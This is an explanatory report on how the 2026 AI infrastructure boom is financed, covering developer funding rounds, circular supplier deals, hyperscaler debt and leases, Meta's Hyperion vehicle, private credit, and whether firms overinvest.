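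### The case that companies invest too little

Competition can leave firms with too little profit and still produce too little AI, because firms ignore what customers gain beyond the price they pay. The annual report's measure of surplus is revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service, so it leaves out this gain.

In the textbook contest, five firms invest $3.24 trillion. If users gain 50 cents beyond what they pay for every dollar of revenue, the best investment for society is $2.25 trillion, and the firms invest 1.4 times that amount. At 80 cents, they invest exactly the right amount. At $1, which is what a constant price elasticity of 2 implies, they invest about a fifth too little. At that elasticity, the firms invest too much only if some of the spending is wasted, for example on duplicated training.

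Even cautious productivity forecasts imply large benefits. The BIS reports that AI saves workers 20 to 50 percent of their time on many tasks, but that estimates of the productivity gain across the whole economy tend to be less than 1 percent a year. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make a $100 trillion world economy about $5 trillion larger after a decade, and a tenth of a point would add $1 trillion. But these figures are for AI as a whole, and much of the gain might have come with a smaller buildout. Judging whether companies invest too much would require knowing how much the last few hundred billion dollars add.

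A small chance of an enormous return can also justify heavy spending. Suppose a $4 trillion investment normally returns $3 trillion but has a small chance of returning $30 trillion. It breaks even on average if that chance is about 3.7 percent. At 5 percent the expected profit is $350 billion, and at 2 percent the expected loss is $460 billion. Nobody can measure such probabilities that precisely, but GATE's very high recommended spending is based on the same logic.

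*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that developers would earn such a return even if AI could automate most work. Automation moves income from workers, who spend much of it, to owners of capital, who invest more of it. The consumer market that developers rely on to recover their investment could then shrink. Companies that foresee this stop paying to automate more tasks, and progress stalls. In a BIS simulation of this outcome, economic growth first rises and later falls below its historical rate of 2 percent a year. In another scenario from the simulation, growth keeps accelerating. Which scenario applies depends partly on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending, which is not yet known.

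### Evidence that would separate the two views

Rental prices after the next large campuses open would be one of the better tests of whether owners have built too much. On the earlier assumptions, a one-gigawatt campus needs to earn about $2.60 per chip-hour if customers rent every chip all the time. If owners can still charge that once supply has caught up, it will be hard to argue that they overbuilt. Prices during a shortage are weaker evidence, because a shortage can itself cause overbuilding. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) warns that firms respond to shortages by committing to future capacity under long contracts, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

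Knowing where new revenue comes from would also help. If a developer adds capacity and its rivals lose about as much revenue as it gains, the contest explanation looks right. If the whole market grows, the investment is more likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's stall in autumn 2026 fits the contest explanation better, but that evidence covers only a couple of months.

If competition drives a company's spending, the company should spend more when a rival does, even if its own customer orders and model results haven't changed. Researchers might be able to test this using orders and spending plans disclosed over several years, but not executives' explanations. They would have to account for good news about AI, which can lead every company to build more at the same time.

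The answer may also differ between parts of the industry. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that chipmakers may already be earning cash while data center developers risk power shortages and equipment that loses value too soon. Companies could be building too many data centers and still spending too little on research that others can use.

Estimates of what users gain from AI would have to separate lasting benefits from spending driven by experimentation or fear of falling behind. In a survey of American business leaders reported by Global Finance, 43 percent worried about losing their competitive advantage to early adopters of AI, while 52 percent named lower costs and greater efficiency as top reasons to invest. Customers who buy AI mainly because their competitors do may stop paying if it doesn't help them, and today's revenue would then overstate future demand for new data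 centers.

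## How AI developers raise money and on what conditions

A developer that commits to paying for computing before its models have earned enough to cover it needs outside money, and most of that money has come from selling new shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a funding round in February in which investors eventually promised $122 billion, which OpenAI never has to repay, for about 14 percent of the company. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

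Long-term purchase contracts are also a form of financing, because the cloud company pays for the chips and buildings first.

### OpenAI's rounds since 2019

Microsoft provided all the money in the first two rows of the table, which lists OpenAI's main rounds.

| Date | New money | Value afterwards | Recent model | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Not disclosed | GPT-2 | Almost none |
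| January 2023 | Reportedly $10 billion | Not disclosed | ChatGPT | Very little |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | o1-preview | About $4 billion in 2024 |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | GPT-4.5 | About $4 billion in 2024 |
| February 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | GPT-5 | $13 billion in 2025 |
| November 2026 | $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | GPT-6 Astra | About $50 billion annualized |

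When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI had neither sales nor a useful product by which to judge it. By the January 2023 round, Microsoft probably knew more than the public did about OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Microsoft's search engine was using the model weeks before OpenAI released it. Of these rounds, the one in January 2023 comes closest to the staged plan in the worked example.

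The March 2025 round does not fit that plan well. It came a month after GPT-4.5, which had disappointed OpenAI, and was about six times the size of the previous round. Investors may have been paying for reasoning models or for ChatGPT's growing audience, or they may have decided before GPT-4.5 came out. In February 2026, OpenAI highlighted its customers, including 9 million paying business users and 1.6 million weekly users of its coding product, Codex.

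Between most of these rounds, models improved, revenue grew, and investors became more enthusiastic about AI in general, so the dates can't show which of these mattered most. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relays a CNBC report of the latest round from November 12. The timing is odd because OpenAI's annualized revenue barely moved in the two months around that date. But revenue had grown a lot since February, and an investor planning to hold the shares for years might not care about two flat months.

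### Anthropic's route to the stock market

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In the second quarter of 2026 it added $10 billion of nonvoting preferred stock, which gives it a share of any gains but no say in running the company. This structure has historically kept such deals out of formal merger review, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

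Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a private funding round in May 2026. On June 1 the company sent regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents, which gave it "the option to go public" if market conditions allowed (Anthropic, 2026). It published the filing in October. The final price of $83 a share was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026).

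The listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). That would buy two one-gigawatt campuses, and Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of the company to raise it. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, so buyers would apparently have paid about $14 billion more for the shares it sold.

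Those buyers had mixed evidence. Revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to the models, because users disliked several Claude releases and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in November, however, Claude Fable 5.2 had set its record on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's value had risen 55 percent since May and its quarterly revenue had risen 47 percent between the second and third quarters, so sales growth alone, without the new model, could account for most of the increase in value. The wider market was weak, with American share indexes falling to seven-month lows on the day of the listing, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

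Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It was raising more to pay for computing it had promised to buy later. A listing is also convenient because the money arrives all at once, so shareholders who dislike the next model can sell their shares but can't withhold a second payment. OpenAI plans its own listing for 2027.

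### Agreements that pay in stages

Several of OpenAI's largest backers arranged to pay in installments. If each payment had depended on the latest model, these agreements would be staged investments as described earlier.

| Agreement | Amount | What releases it | Paid or issued so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, including $10 billion from co-investors | Two payment dates, and a change in OpenAI's corporate form | All |
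| Nvidia, September 2025 | $100 billion | Data center capacity, up to at least 10 gigawatts | No known payment under this plan |
| AMD, October 2025 | 160 million AMD shares | Chip purchases, AMD's share price and technical conditions | No known shares |
| SoftBank, February 2026 | $30 billion | Three fixed dates | All |
| Amazon, February 2026 | $15 billion, then $35 billion | A fixed date, then undisclosed milestones or a US listing | All |

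SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on OpenAI's corporate form. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI and capped what investors could earn, and SoftBank could cut its total investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could ask for their money back if the company took more than two years to restructure.

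SoftBank's next $30 billion investment had no such test. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) schedules three $10 billion payments, on the first of April, July and October. SoftBank funded the July payment with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term funding. Fixed dates give an investor time to find the money, but they don't let it stop paying if a model performs poorly. By October, SoftBank had invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owned about 13 percent of it.

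Amazon's agreement is the only one that may have mentioned AI progress. Under Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the $35 billion would be due when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, and the commitment would expire at the end of 2028. Amazon kept the milestones confidential. 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the alternative to a listing was a major technical breakthrough.

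Amazon paid before either condition was met, as it was free to do. It sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion in July, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. Microsoft had almost exclusive rights to sell cloud services to OpenAI and had considered suing over the Amazon deal. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in April, and 张 reports that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after that. So in practice the money seems to have depended on whether Amazon could sell computing to OpenAI.

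Nvidia's plan was the most closely linked to construction. It would invest $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Instead, Nvidia put $30 billion into the February 2026 round, paying the last $10 billion by early October (凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026)). It is unclear whether this investment formally replaced the larger plan.

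AMD, Nvidia's main rival, offers OpenAI shares in return for buying AMD chips. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price) for 160 million shares at one cent each. The first batch becomes available after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips, and the last only after OpenAI and its partners have bought six gigawatts and AMD's share price has reached $600. The warrant expires in October 2030. AMD had 1.62 billion shares worth about $165 each when it signed, according to RTÉ, so the full warrant would give OpenAI 9 percent of the enlarged company.

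At $600 a share, those 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. If six gigawatts of AMD equipment cost as much as the Nvidia equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, OpenAI would pay about $168 billion for it and get more than half of that back in stock. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost of this discount only after their own shares had more than tripled in value.

None of the published triggers depends on a benchmark score, a training loss or any other measure of a model. AMD's technical conditions concern getting its chips to work at scale. Investors have reason to prefer triggers such as a date, a listing or a delivered gigawatt because lawyers can check them, whereas two tests of the same skill can rank models in opposite orders, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. A supplier also earns its money when the customer installs chips, regardless of how good the resulting model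 is.

Model results can still affect whether investors take part in the next round and at what price. OpenAI went back to investors in March 2025, February 2026 and November 2026, and each time they could have refused. The rounds themselves are therefore the main points at which investors can respond to model results, since the payment schedules within each round mostly deal with other risks.

### One circular deal from investment to purchase

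Amazon and Nvidia together supplied $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, or about two thirds, and both sell computing to OpenAI. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

Amazon's side of it is the easiest to follow. On February 27, 2026, it signed the investment agreement, and on the same day the two companies signed a contract for OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud. OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, as Amazon told shareholders with its first-quarter results. By the end of July, OpenAI had the $50 billion and Amazon had about 5 percent of OpenAI. As OpenAI uses the chips, it pays Amazon rent. At the $10 billion a year estimated earlier for a gigawatt of Nvidia chips with power, two gigawatts would cost $20 billion, so Amazon's investment would cover two and a half years of rent.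 (Trainium is probably cheaper, in which case the money would last longer.)

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and $4 billion of operating profit. It now has $6 billion less cash and owns shares it bought for $10 billion. If the shares keep their value, it has made a good deal. If they become worthless, it has lost the $6 billion it spent providing the computing, even though its cloud business reported a profit.

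One argument for such deals is that the supplier knows more about the customer than most outside investors do. Amazon, for example, can see how much computing a developer uses and how quickly that use is growing. It can also offer better terms than a bank, because part of each dollar it provides comes back to it as profit. And it shares the risk, since it loses money if the developer fails. When OpenAI and AMD announced the warrant, they said it would "further align strategic interests." AMD's contract describes the warrant more directly, as an incentive to make "substantial purchases."

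The main objection is that the purchases make demand look stronger than it is. Amazon says its chip business has passed $20 billion of annualized revenue and is growing at triple-digit percentages a year, but outsiders can't tell how much of that comes from customers Amazon has financed. Rising share prices can also make its profits look stronger. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) notes that its "other income" includes increases in the estimated value of its Anthropic stake.

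Supplier financing is a more serious concern if the developer could not pay without it. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion roughly equals its computing budget for 2026, so revenue could cover the computing but not salaries and other expenses as well. Without investors, OpenAI would have to buy less computing, though probably not dramatically less, so the demand is only partly circular.

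The other objection is that losses could compound. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose its investment and a customer at the same time, and would have to find another user for two gigawatts of specialized chips. Anthropic also uses Trainium and might take them, but not if OpenAI had failed because demand for AI was falling everywhere. In that case, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose value too. *The AI investment race* finds that one firm's failure spreads more easily when financial links are concentrated in a few companies. Debt spreads the losses further, and some of OpenAI's share capital came from SoftBank's bridge loan.

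### How firm the computing commitments are

Anthropic's compute commitments have risen slightly to $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Adding the proceeds of the listing to Mowshowitz's figure gives Anthropic about $212 billion in cash. If payments after the first year's $70 billion are spread evenly until the end of 2030, this cash would cover a little over two years of payments even with no revenue, provided Anthropic had no other costs.

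In October 2026, Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases by Anthropic, much of which the company owes whether or not it uses the capacity (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Other agreements guarantee far less than their headline value. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $45 billion by May 2029, but under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, either side can leave with 90 days' notice (InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*). At $1.25 billion a month, payments over the notice period would total less than $4 billion. Anthropic could also lose the chips at short notice if SpaceX wanted them for its own models.

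Similarly, OpenAI's announced deal with AMD covers six gigawatts, but only the first is a binding purchase. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The periods differ, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a cut, but it suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was for later years or for capacity that OpenAI could still turn down.

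Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that signing for too little computing capacity sends customers to competitors, while signing for too much could leave the company unable to pay. In December 2025, he said Anthropic plans its capacity around roughly the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, a level that growth should exceed nine times out of ten.

A standard formula for ordering stock before demand is known shows how cautious that is. The best percentile to plan for is:

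cost of ordering $1 too little ÷ (cost of $1 too little + cost of $1 too much)

Suppose a developer that runs short can buy extra computing at a 50 percent premium, while unused computing is a total loss. Then the best percentile of its forecasts to plan for is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or about the 33rd. Planning for the 10th is right only if each dollar of unused computing does $4.50 of damage, which is possible if overcommitting could bankrupt the company. If the developer couldn't buy extra computing at any price, it should commit to more. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter is what one would expect if it had planned for slow growth and then grown faster. The percentile comes from the company's own forecasts, so the plan is only as cautious as those forecasts.

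Anthropic is also trying to pass some of the risk on to its customers. Kahn reports that it offers businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum payments. So far these contracts cover only a small fraction of what Anthropic owes.

A supplier may renegotiate even a firm contract if the customer can't pay. If it forces a developer into bankruptcy, it gets back a campus full of aging chips and, if it is also a shareholder, destroys its own investment. Amazon, for example, would have good reasons to let OpenAI or Anthropic pay later. Lenders who relied on the same contract to finance a building would have less to gain from waiting.

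## How data center owners raise money and where the limits lie

Data center owners pay for the building and the chips years before rent has covered their cost. Until recently, the largest owners, the hyperscalers, could mostly pay from operating cash flow, the cash their existing businesses bring in. The Dallas Fed reported in February 2026 that much of the first $500 billion to $600 billion invested since 2023 seemed to have come from the hyperscalers' retained earnings. When a company pays this way, its shareholders bear the whole loss if demand falls short.

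### When spending overtook cash flow

The five largest hyperscalers had capital expenditures of about $97 billion in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the total is projected to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

Spending in the third quarter of 2026 fits that projection. Fitzgerald (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure at four of the five companies, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table combines the spending plans he recorded with the cash flow and cloud figures that 王 (*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, 2026) collected from the companies' results.

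| Company | Growth in cloud revenue | Free cash flow, third quarter | 2026 spending plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39% | −$33.5 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | 103% | −$9.1 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | – | −$2.1 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | 48% (Azure) | $18.6 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

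Together the four spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. The sum is approximate because companies define free cash flow differently, and Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine. Amazon's free cash flow has changed the most. It was −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier.

A November 2026 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that data center builders brought in an average of $197.5 billion a quarter from operations between late 2024 and mid-2026 and invested $196.4 billion (EconoTimes, *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026). The investment figure must include more than data centers, since the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure averaged only about $100 billion a quarter in 2025. The builders' net borrowing was $30.2 billion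 a quarter, up from $3.2 billion in the years before ChatGPT.

The builders also paid shareholders 13.6 percent of operating cash flow, or about $27 billion a quarter. Over that period, they borrowed roughly as much as they paid out, so they could have avoided most of the new debt by suspending the payouts. Doing so now would avoid a smaller share of borrowing, because the $26 billion shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 came before any payouts.

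Chipmakers, by contrast, brought in $41 billion a quarter from operations, invested $23 billion, and repaid more debt than they took on. A chipmaker gets paid when it delivers the chips, so the buyer bears most of the risk that nobody will want to use them later.

### Bonds and leases

A bond from Amazon is a claim on all of Amazon's income. If Amazon's new data centers stood empty, bondholders would still be paid as long as the rest of the company earned enough, and shareholders would bear the loss first. This makes bonds the cheapest way for a hyperscaler to borrow.

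AI companies raised $79 billion from bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, Amazon has issued about $99 billion, Alphabet $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, and Microsoft none, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill manages bond investments at Invesco, which may own some of this debt. Forecasts for all hyperscalers in 2026 range from just over $305 billion, from the Bank of England, to more than $400 billion, from the rating agency S&P, though the two probably don't count the same companies.

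Brill argues that the borrowers can carry this debt. Since the end of 2024, hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion, while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization have grown by $323 billion. But this measure of earnings excludes the cost of chips wearing out and becoming outdated. The one-gigawatt campus priced earlier has to earn $9.5 billion a year, and about $6 billion of that only makes up for the lost value of its equipment and buildings.

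A lease moves the construction cost to a landlord. If demand falls short, the tenant still owes rent until the lease ends, but then the landlord and its lenders are left with an empty building. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate from the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets. He also warns landlords that a hyperscaler with more computing capacity than it needs might move its work from leased buildings to ones it owns.

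When a tenant's credit is too weak, a larger company sometimes backs the lease. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026) describes one such arrangement. TeraWulf builds and runs data centers, and the startup Fluidstack rents computing there to serve AI customers. Alphabet supports part of Fluidstack's lease obligations and has received shares in TeraWulf, but it may have to pay if Fluidstack can't. Nvidia has promised to make up the difference if certain data centers lose too much value, so it takes back some of the risk it shed by selling the chips.

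### Who owns Hyperion and who lends to it

Meta started building Hyperion in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. The project now belongs to Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle (a separate company that exists to own the project and borrow against it).

Beignet then issued $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides at Columbia Business School. No American company had ever sold a larger investment-grade bond (one that rating agencies consider relatively safe). The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, Fortune (2025) reported, and the bond investor Pimco also bought some, according to The Information.

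Blue Owl's price values the owners' combined stake at about $3.1 billion, so debt pays for nearly all of the project:

$27.3 billion ÷ ($27.3 billion + $3.1 billion) ≈ 90%

On Meta's own balance sheet, the equivalent figure at the end of 2025 was 25 percent.

The money raised for Hyperion probably doesn't cover any chips. The first phase will draw about two gigawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power equipment for a campus that size cost about $27 billion, and the computing equipment would cost another $58 billion. He notes that hyperscalers largely pay for computing equipment themselves and use outside debt for buildings and power.

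S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one notch below Meta's rating. The rating is high for a company with 90 percent debt and a single unfinished asset because Meta has taken on most of the risk. findvalue23 explains in the investment blog post *Study* that Meta covers construction costs above 105 percent of the budget. Meta also has to pay rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, though it gets credits that the owner refunds gradually.

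### What happens if Meta leaves

Meta has five successive four-year leases on the campus, the last of which ends in 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal it can give up part or all of the campus. The owner then puts whatever Meta gives up on sale, and if the price is below a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, according to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, so it should apply at all four renewal dates.

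The table shows what leaving could cost, assuming that Beignet repays the bonds in equal yearly installments from 2029 at their initial yield of 6.58 percent, that the guaranteed minimum always equals the remaining debt, and that a buyer offers only $10 billion for the whole campus.

| Meta leaves in | Debt still owed | Meta pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 2037 | $20.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
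| 2041 | $15.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 2045 | $8.5 billion | Nothing |

On these assumptions, Meta bears the loss for most of the project's life. Blue Owl's funds could lose their $2.5 billion, because a sale that only repays the debt leaves nothing for the owners. The bondholders lose money only if the campus has lost value and Meta can't pay what it owes. That could happen if a collapse in AI spending hurt Meta badly enough, but Meta has a large advertising business to pay from.

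Borrowing this way is expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the same sum directly at an interest rate at least one percentage point lower. On $27 billion, one point adds $270 million in interest in the first year, and he estimates the extra interest over the life of the bonds at more than $5 billion. Meta pays this extra interest through higher rent.

In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Accounting rules don't require it to record either the later leases or the guarantee, even though it will have to honor one of them. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this helps Meta's shares keep the high valuation of a software company, a benefit he considers far larger than the extra interest. His argument depends on shareholders reacting less to a guarantee than to ordinary debt. Meta also gets some flexibility, especially in the 2040s, when leaving would cost much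 less.

The bond sale came six months after Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, the model that didn't clearly outperform its competitors. Lenders had little reason to care about Behemoth's performance, because Meta owed them the money whether or not its models improved. A project as large as Hyperion could therefore go ahead without the evidence from intermediate models that an investor in an AI developer would want.

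### Private credit

Private credit funds collect money from large institutions, lend it directly to companies and usually hold the loans until they mature. They can negotiate terms that suit a half-built data center, a project many banks and bond investors would avoid. If the borrower fails and its collateral sells for less than it owes, the institutions behind the fund bear the loss. These institutions usually can't withdraw early, so bad loans are less likely to cause a run than they would be at a bank.

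Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin, find that these funds' outstanding loans to AI companies have grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. That is nearly 8 percent of all private credit. The loans are larger than those to other companies, but the terms are very similar:

| Average loan | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $169 million | $90 million |
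| Interest above the benchmark rate | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Maturity | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Share with collateral | 46% | 48% |

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that these ordinary interest rates conflict with the very high share prices of AI companies, so either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. Suppose two companies each have a 5 percent chance of failing, and if they survive, the first will double in value and the second will grow tenfold. A lender should charge both the same rate, because it is owed the same amount however much they grow, while a shareholder should pay far more for the second.

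The data are also weaker evidence about data centers than they seem. The "AI companies" in the sample include firms in big data and cloud technology, and a loan of $169 million would buy only about 2 percent of a 200-megawatt campus. The biggest danger is probably among smaller cloud companies that borrow against their chips. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* describes a scenario in which businesses disappointed with AI cut their software budgets, cloud revenue slows, and mid-sized providers default on loans backed by chips that few others want to buy.

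### What limits further borrowing

Credit ratings limit borrowing mainly by making it more expensive. On October 30, 2026, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P thinks Meta has fewer ways to earn money from AI than its peers do. S&P expects Meta's capital expenditure to exceed $225 billion in 2027, and its debt to rise from about 0.1 times yearly earnings in 2025, possibly to more than 1.0 times in 2027.

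Meta's third-quarter results help explain the jump. Its operations brought in $32.8 billion, or about $131 billion at a yearly rate. If that grew 26 percent, matching its revenue growth, it would reach $165 billion and leave Meta about $60 billion short of its expected spending. A negative outlook means a downgrade is possible within two years, but one notch lower would still be a strong rating. A vehicle like Beignet doesn't avoid this limit, because its rating depends on Meta's.

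Investors also don't want too much exposure to the same few companies. A pension fund that owns Meta's shares, Meta's bonds and Beignet's bonds has three investments that could all lose value for the same reason. Shares in data center landlords used to offer some protection from falls in technology shares, but Van Nieuwerburgh finds that this protection has weakened. The landlords' shares once moved about half as much as the market and now move about as much as it does.

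Lending is concentrated too. According to his slides, the five largest lenders have 60 to 70 percent of the private credit market for data centers. If one or two of them reached their limit for a tenant, the rest might struggle to replace them.

Chips are poor collateral for long loans. Suppose a company borrows $80 against $100 of chips whose resale value falls by 30 percent a year. The table compares two loans repaid in equal steps:

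| After | Value of chips | Owed on a 5-year loan | Owed on a 10-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $70 | $64 | $72 |
| 2 years | $49 | $48 | $64 |
| 3 years | $34 | $32 | $56 |
| 4 years | $24 | $16 | $48 |
| 5 years | $17 | $0 | $40 |

The chips always cover the five-year loan, though narrowly, but they never cover the ten-year loan after the first year. This is one practical reason why lenders, as Brill observes, increasingly ask for faster repayment and prefer completed projects. PREA Quarterly (2026), a real estate investment journal, similarly warns of chips losing their value before their leases end. Even so, Amazon plans to raise up to $80 billion against hardware, according to 冀. If Amazon itself has to repay the loan, its lenders depend less on the chips' resale value than a small cloud company's lenders would.

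The last limit is hard to measure because many obligations are off the balance sheet. The St. Louis Fed study found that debt at ten large technology companies, including chipmakers, fell from nearly 30 percent of assets in 2023 to about 25 percent in early 2026, compared with about 34 percent at other listed companies. The study left out future lease payments and purchase obligations, so these ratios may understate the companies' risk.

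The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That is roughly five times what the builders in the St. Louis study earn from operations in a year. The companies won't owe all of it at once, and they may never have to pay on some of the guarantees. But the guarantees are most likely to come due when demand for AI is weak, which is also when the companies would have less cash to pay them.

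### The market falls of autumn 2026

Official concern about AI financing grew during 2026. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks moderate, partly because AI investment was only about half as large, relative to the economy, as the rise in technology investment during the dotcom boom. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Federal Reserve staff thought low debt at most technology firms left room for more borrowing. By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it was making stress in one market more likely to spread to others.

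Shareholders had already become nervous. Meta's shares fell sharply on October 22 after results that *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) described as strong at first glance. A week later, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent, their worst day since the company was listed, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Weak advertising sales and a drop in profit contributed to that fall, so it wasn't only a reaction to data centers.

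The largest losses came in mid-November. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, before prices partly recovered. Hedge funds made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Xinhua reported another sell-off in technology shares on December 4.

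Bond investors stayed much calmer. Brill reports that at the end of November they still demanded less than 0.8 percentage points of extra yield from investment-grade companies over government bonds. This premium had widened for the leading cloud companies between September 2025 and July 2026, and Oracle's debt in particular had come under pressure. But borrowing is still expensive when government bond yields are high, even if the premium is low. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, said in an interview that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed this high for more than a quarter or two.

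None of the four largest spenders has announced a cut for lack of money. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Amazon and Alphabet kept their plans unchanged. Tesla, a much smaller spender, reduced its plan from over $25 billion to over $20 billion, but that budget also pays for factories and robots. These announcements came in October, before the worst of the market falls, so they can't show how the companies responded to the falls.

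### Whether cash flow or credit will set the pace

S&P and Brill both expect the cash shortage to be temporary. Brill forecasts that hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and be positive again by 2029. Cloud revenue is growing fast enough to make this plausible, and customers have signed contracts for much of the future growth. Microsoft alone has $677 billion of contracted business that it has not yet delivered, 73 percent more than a year earlier. However, some of these orders come from AI developers that need outside money to pay for them, so those orders are less certain.

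A fairly small error in the revenue forecast could make the shortfall much larger. S&P expects six hyperscalers to make $1.3 trillion in capital expenditures in 2027. If Brill's $200 billion shortfall applies to the same group, their operations would bring in about $1.1 trillion. If they brought in 10 percent less, the shortfall would rise to $310 billion, and the companies would have to borrow the extra money just as lenders were learning that demand was weaker than expected.

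Brill also thinks credit could influence how fast companies build, and stricter loan terms would probably matter more than higher interest rates. With $3 billion from the owners, a project can support $30 billion of construction if lenders provide 90 percent of the cost, as they did for Hyperion, but only $10 billion if they provide 70 percent. Raising the return that investors require on a one-gigawatt campus from 8 to 12 percent increases what the campus has to earn by less than a fifth.

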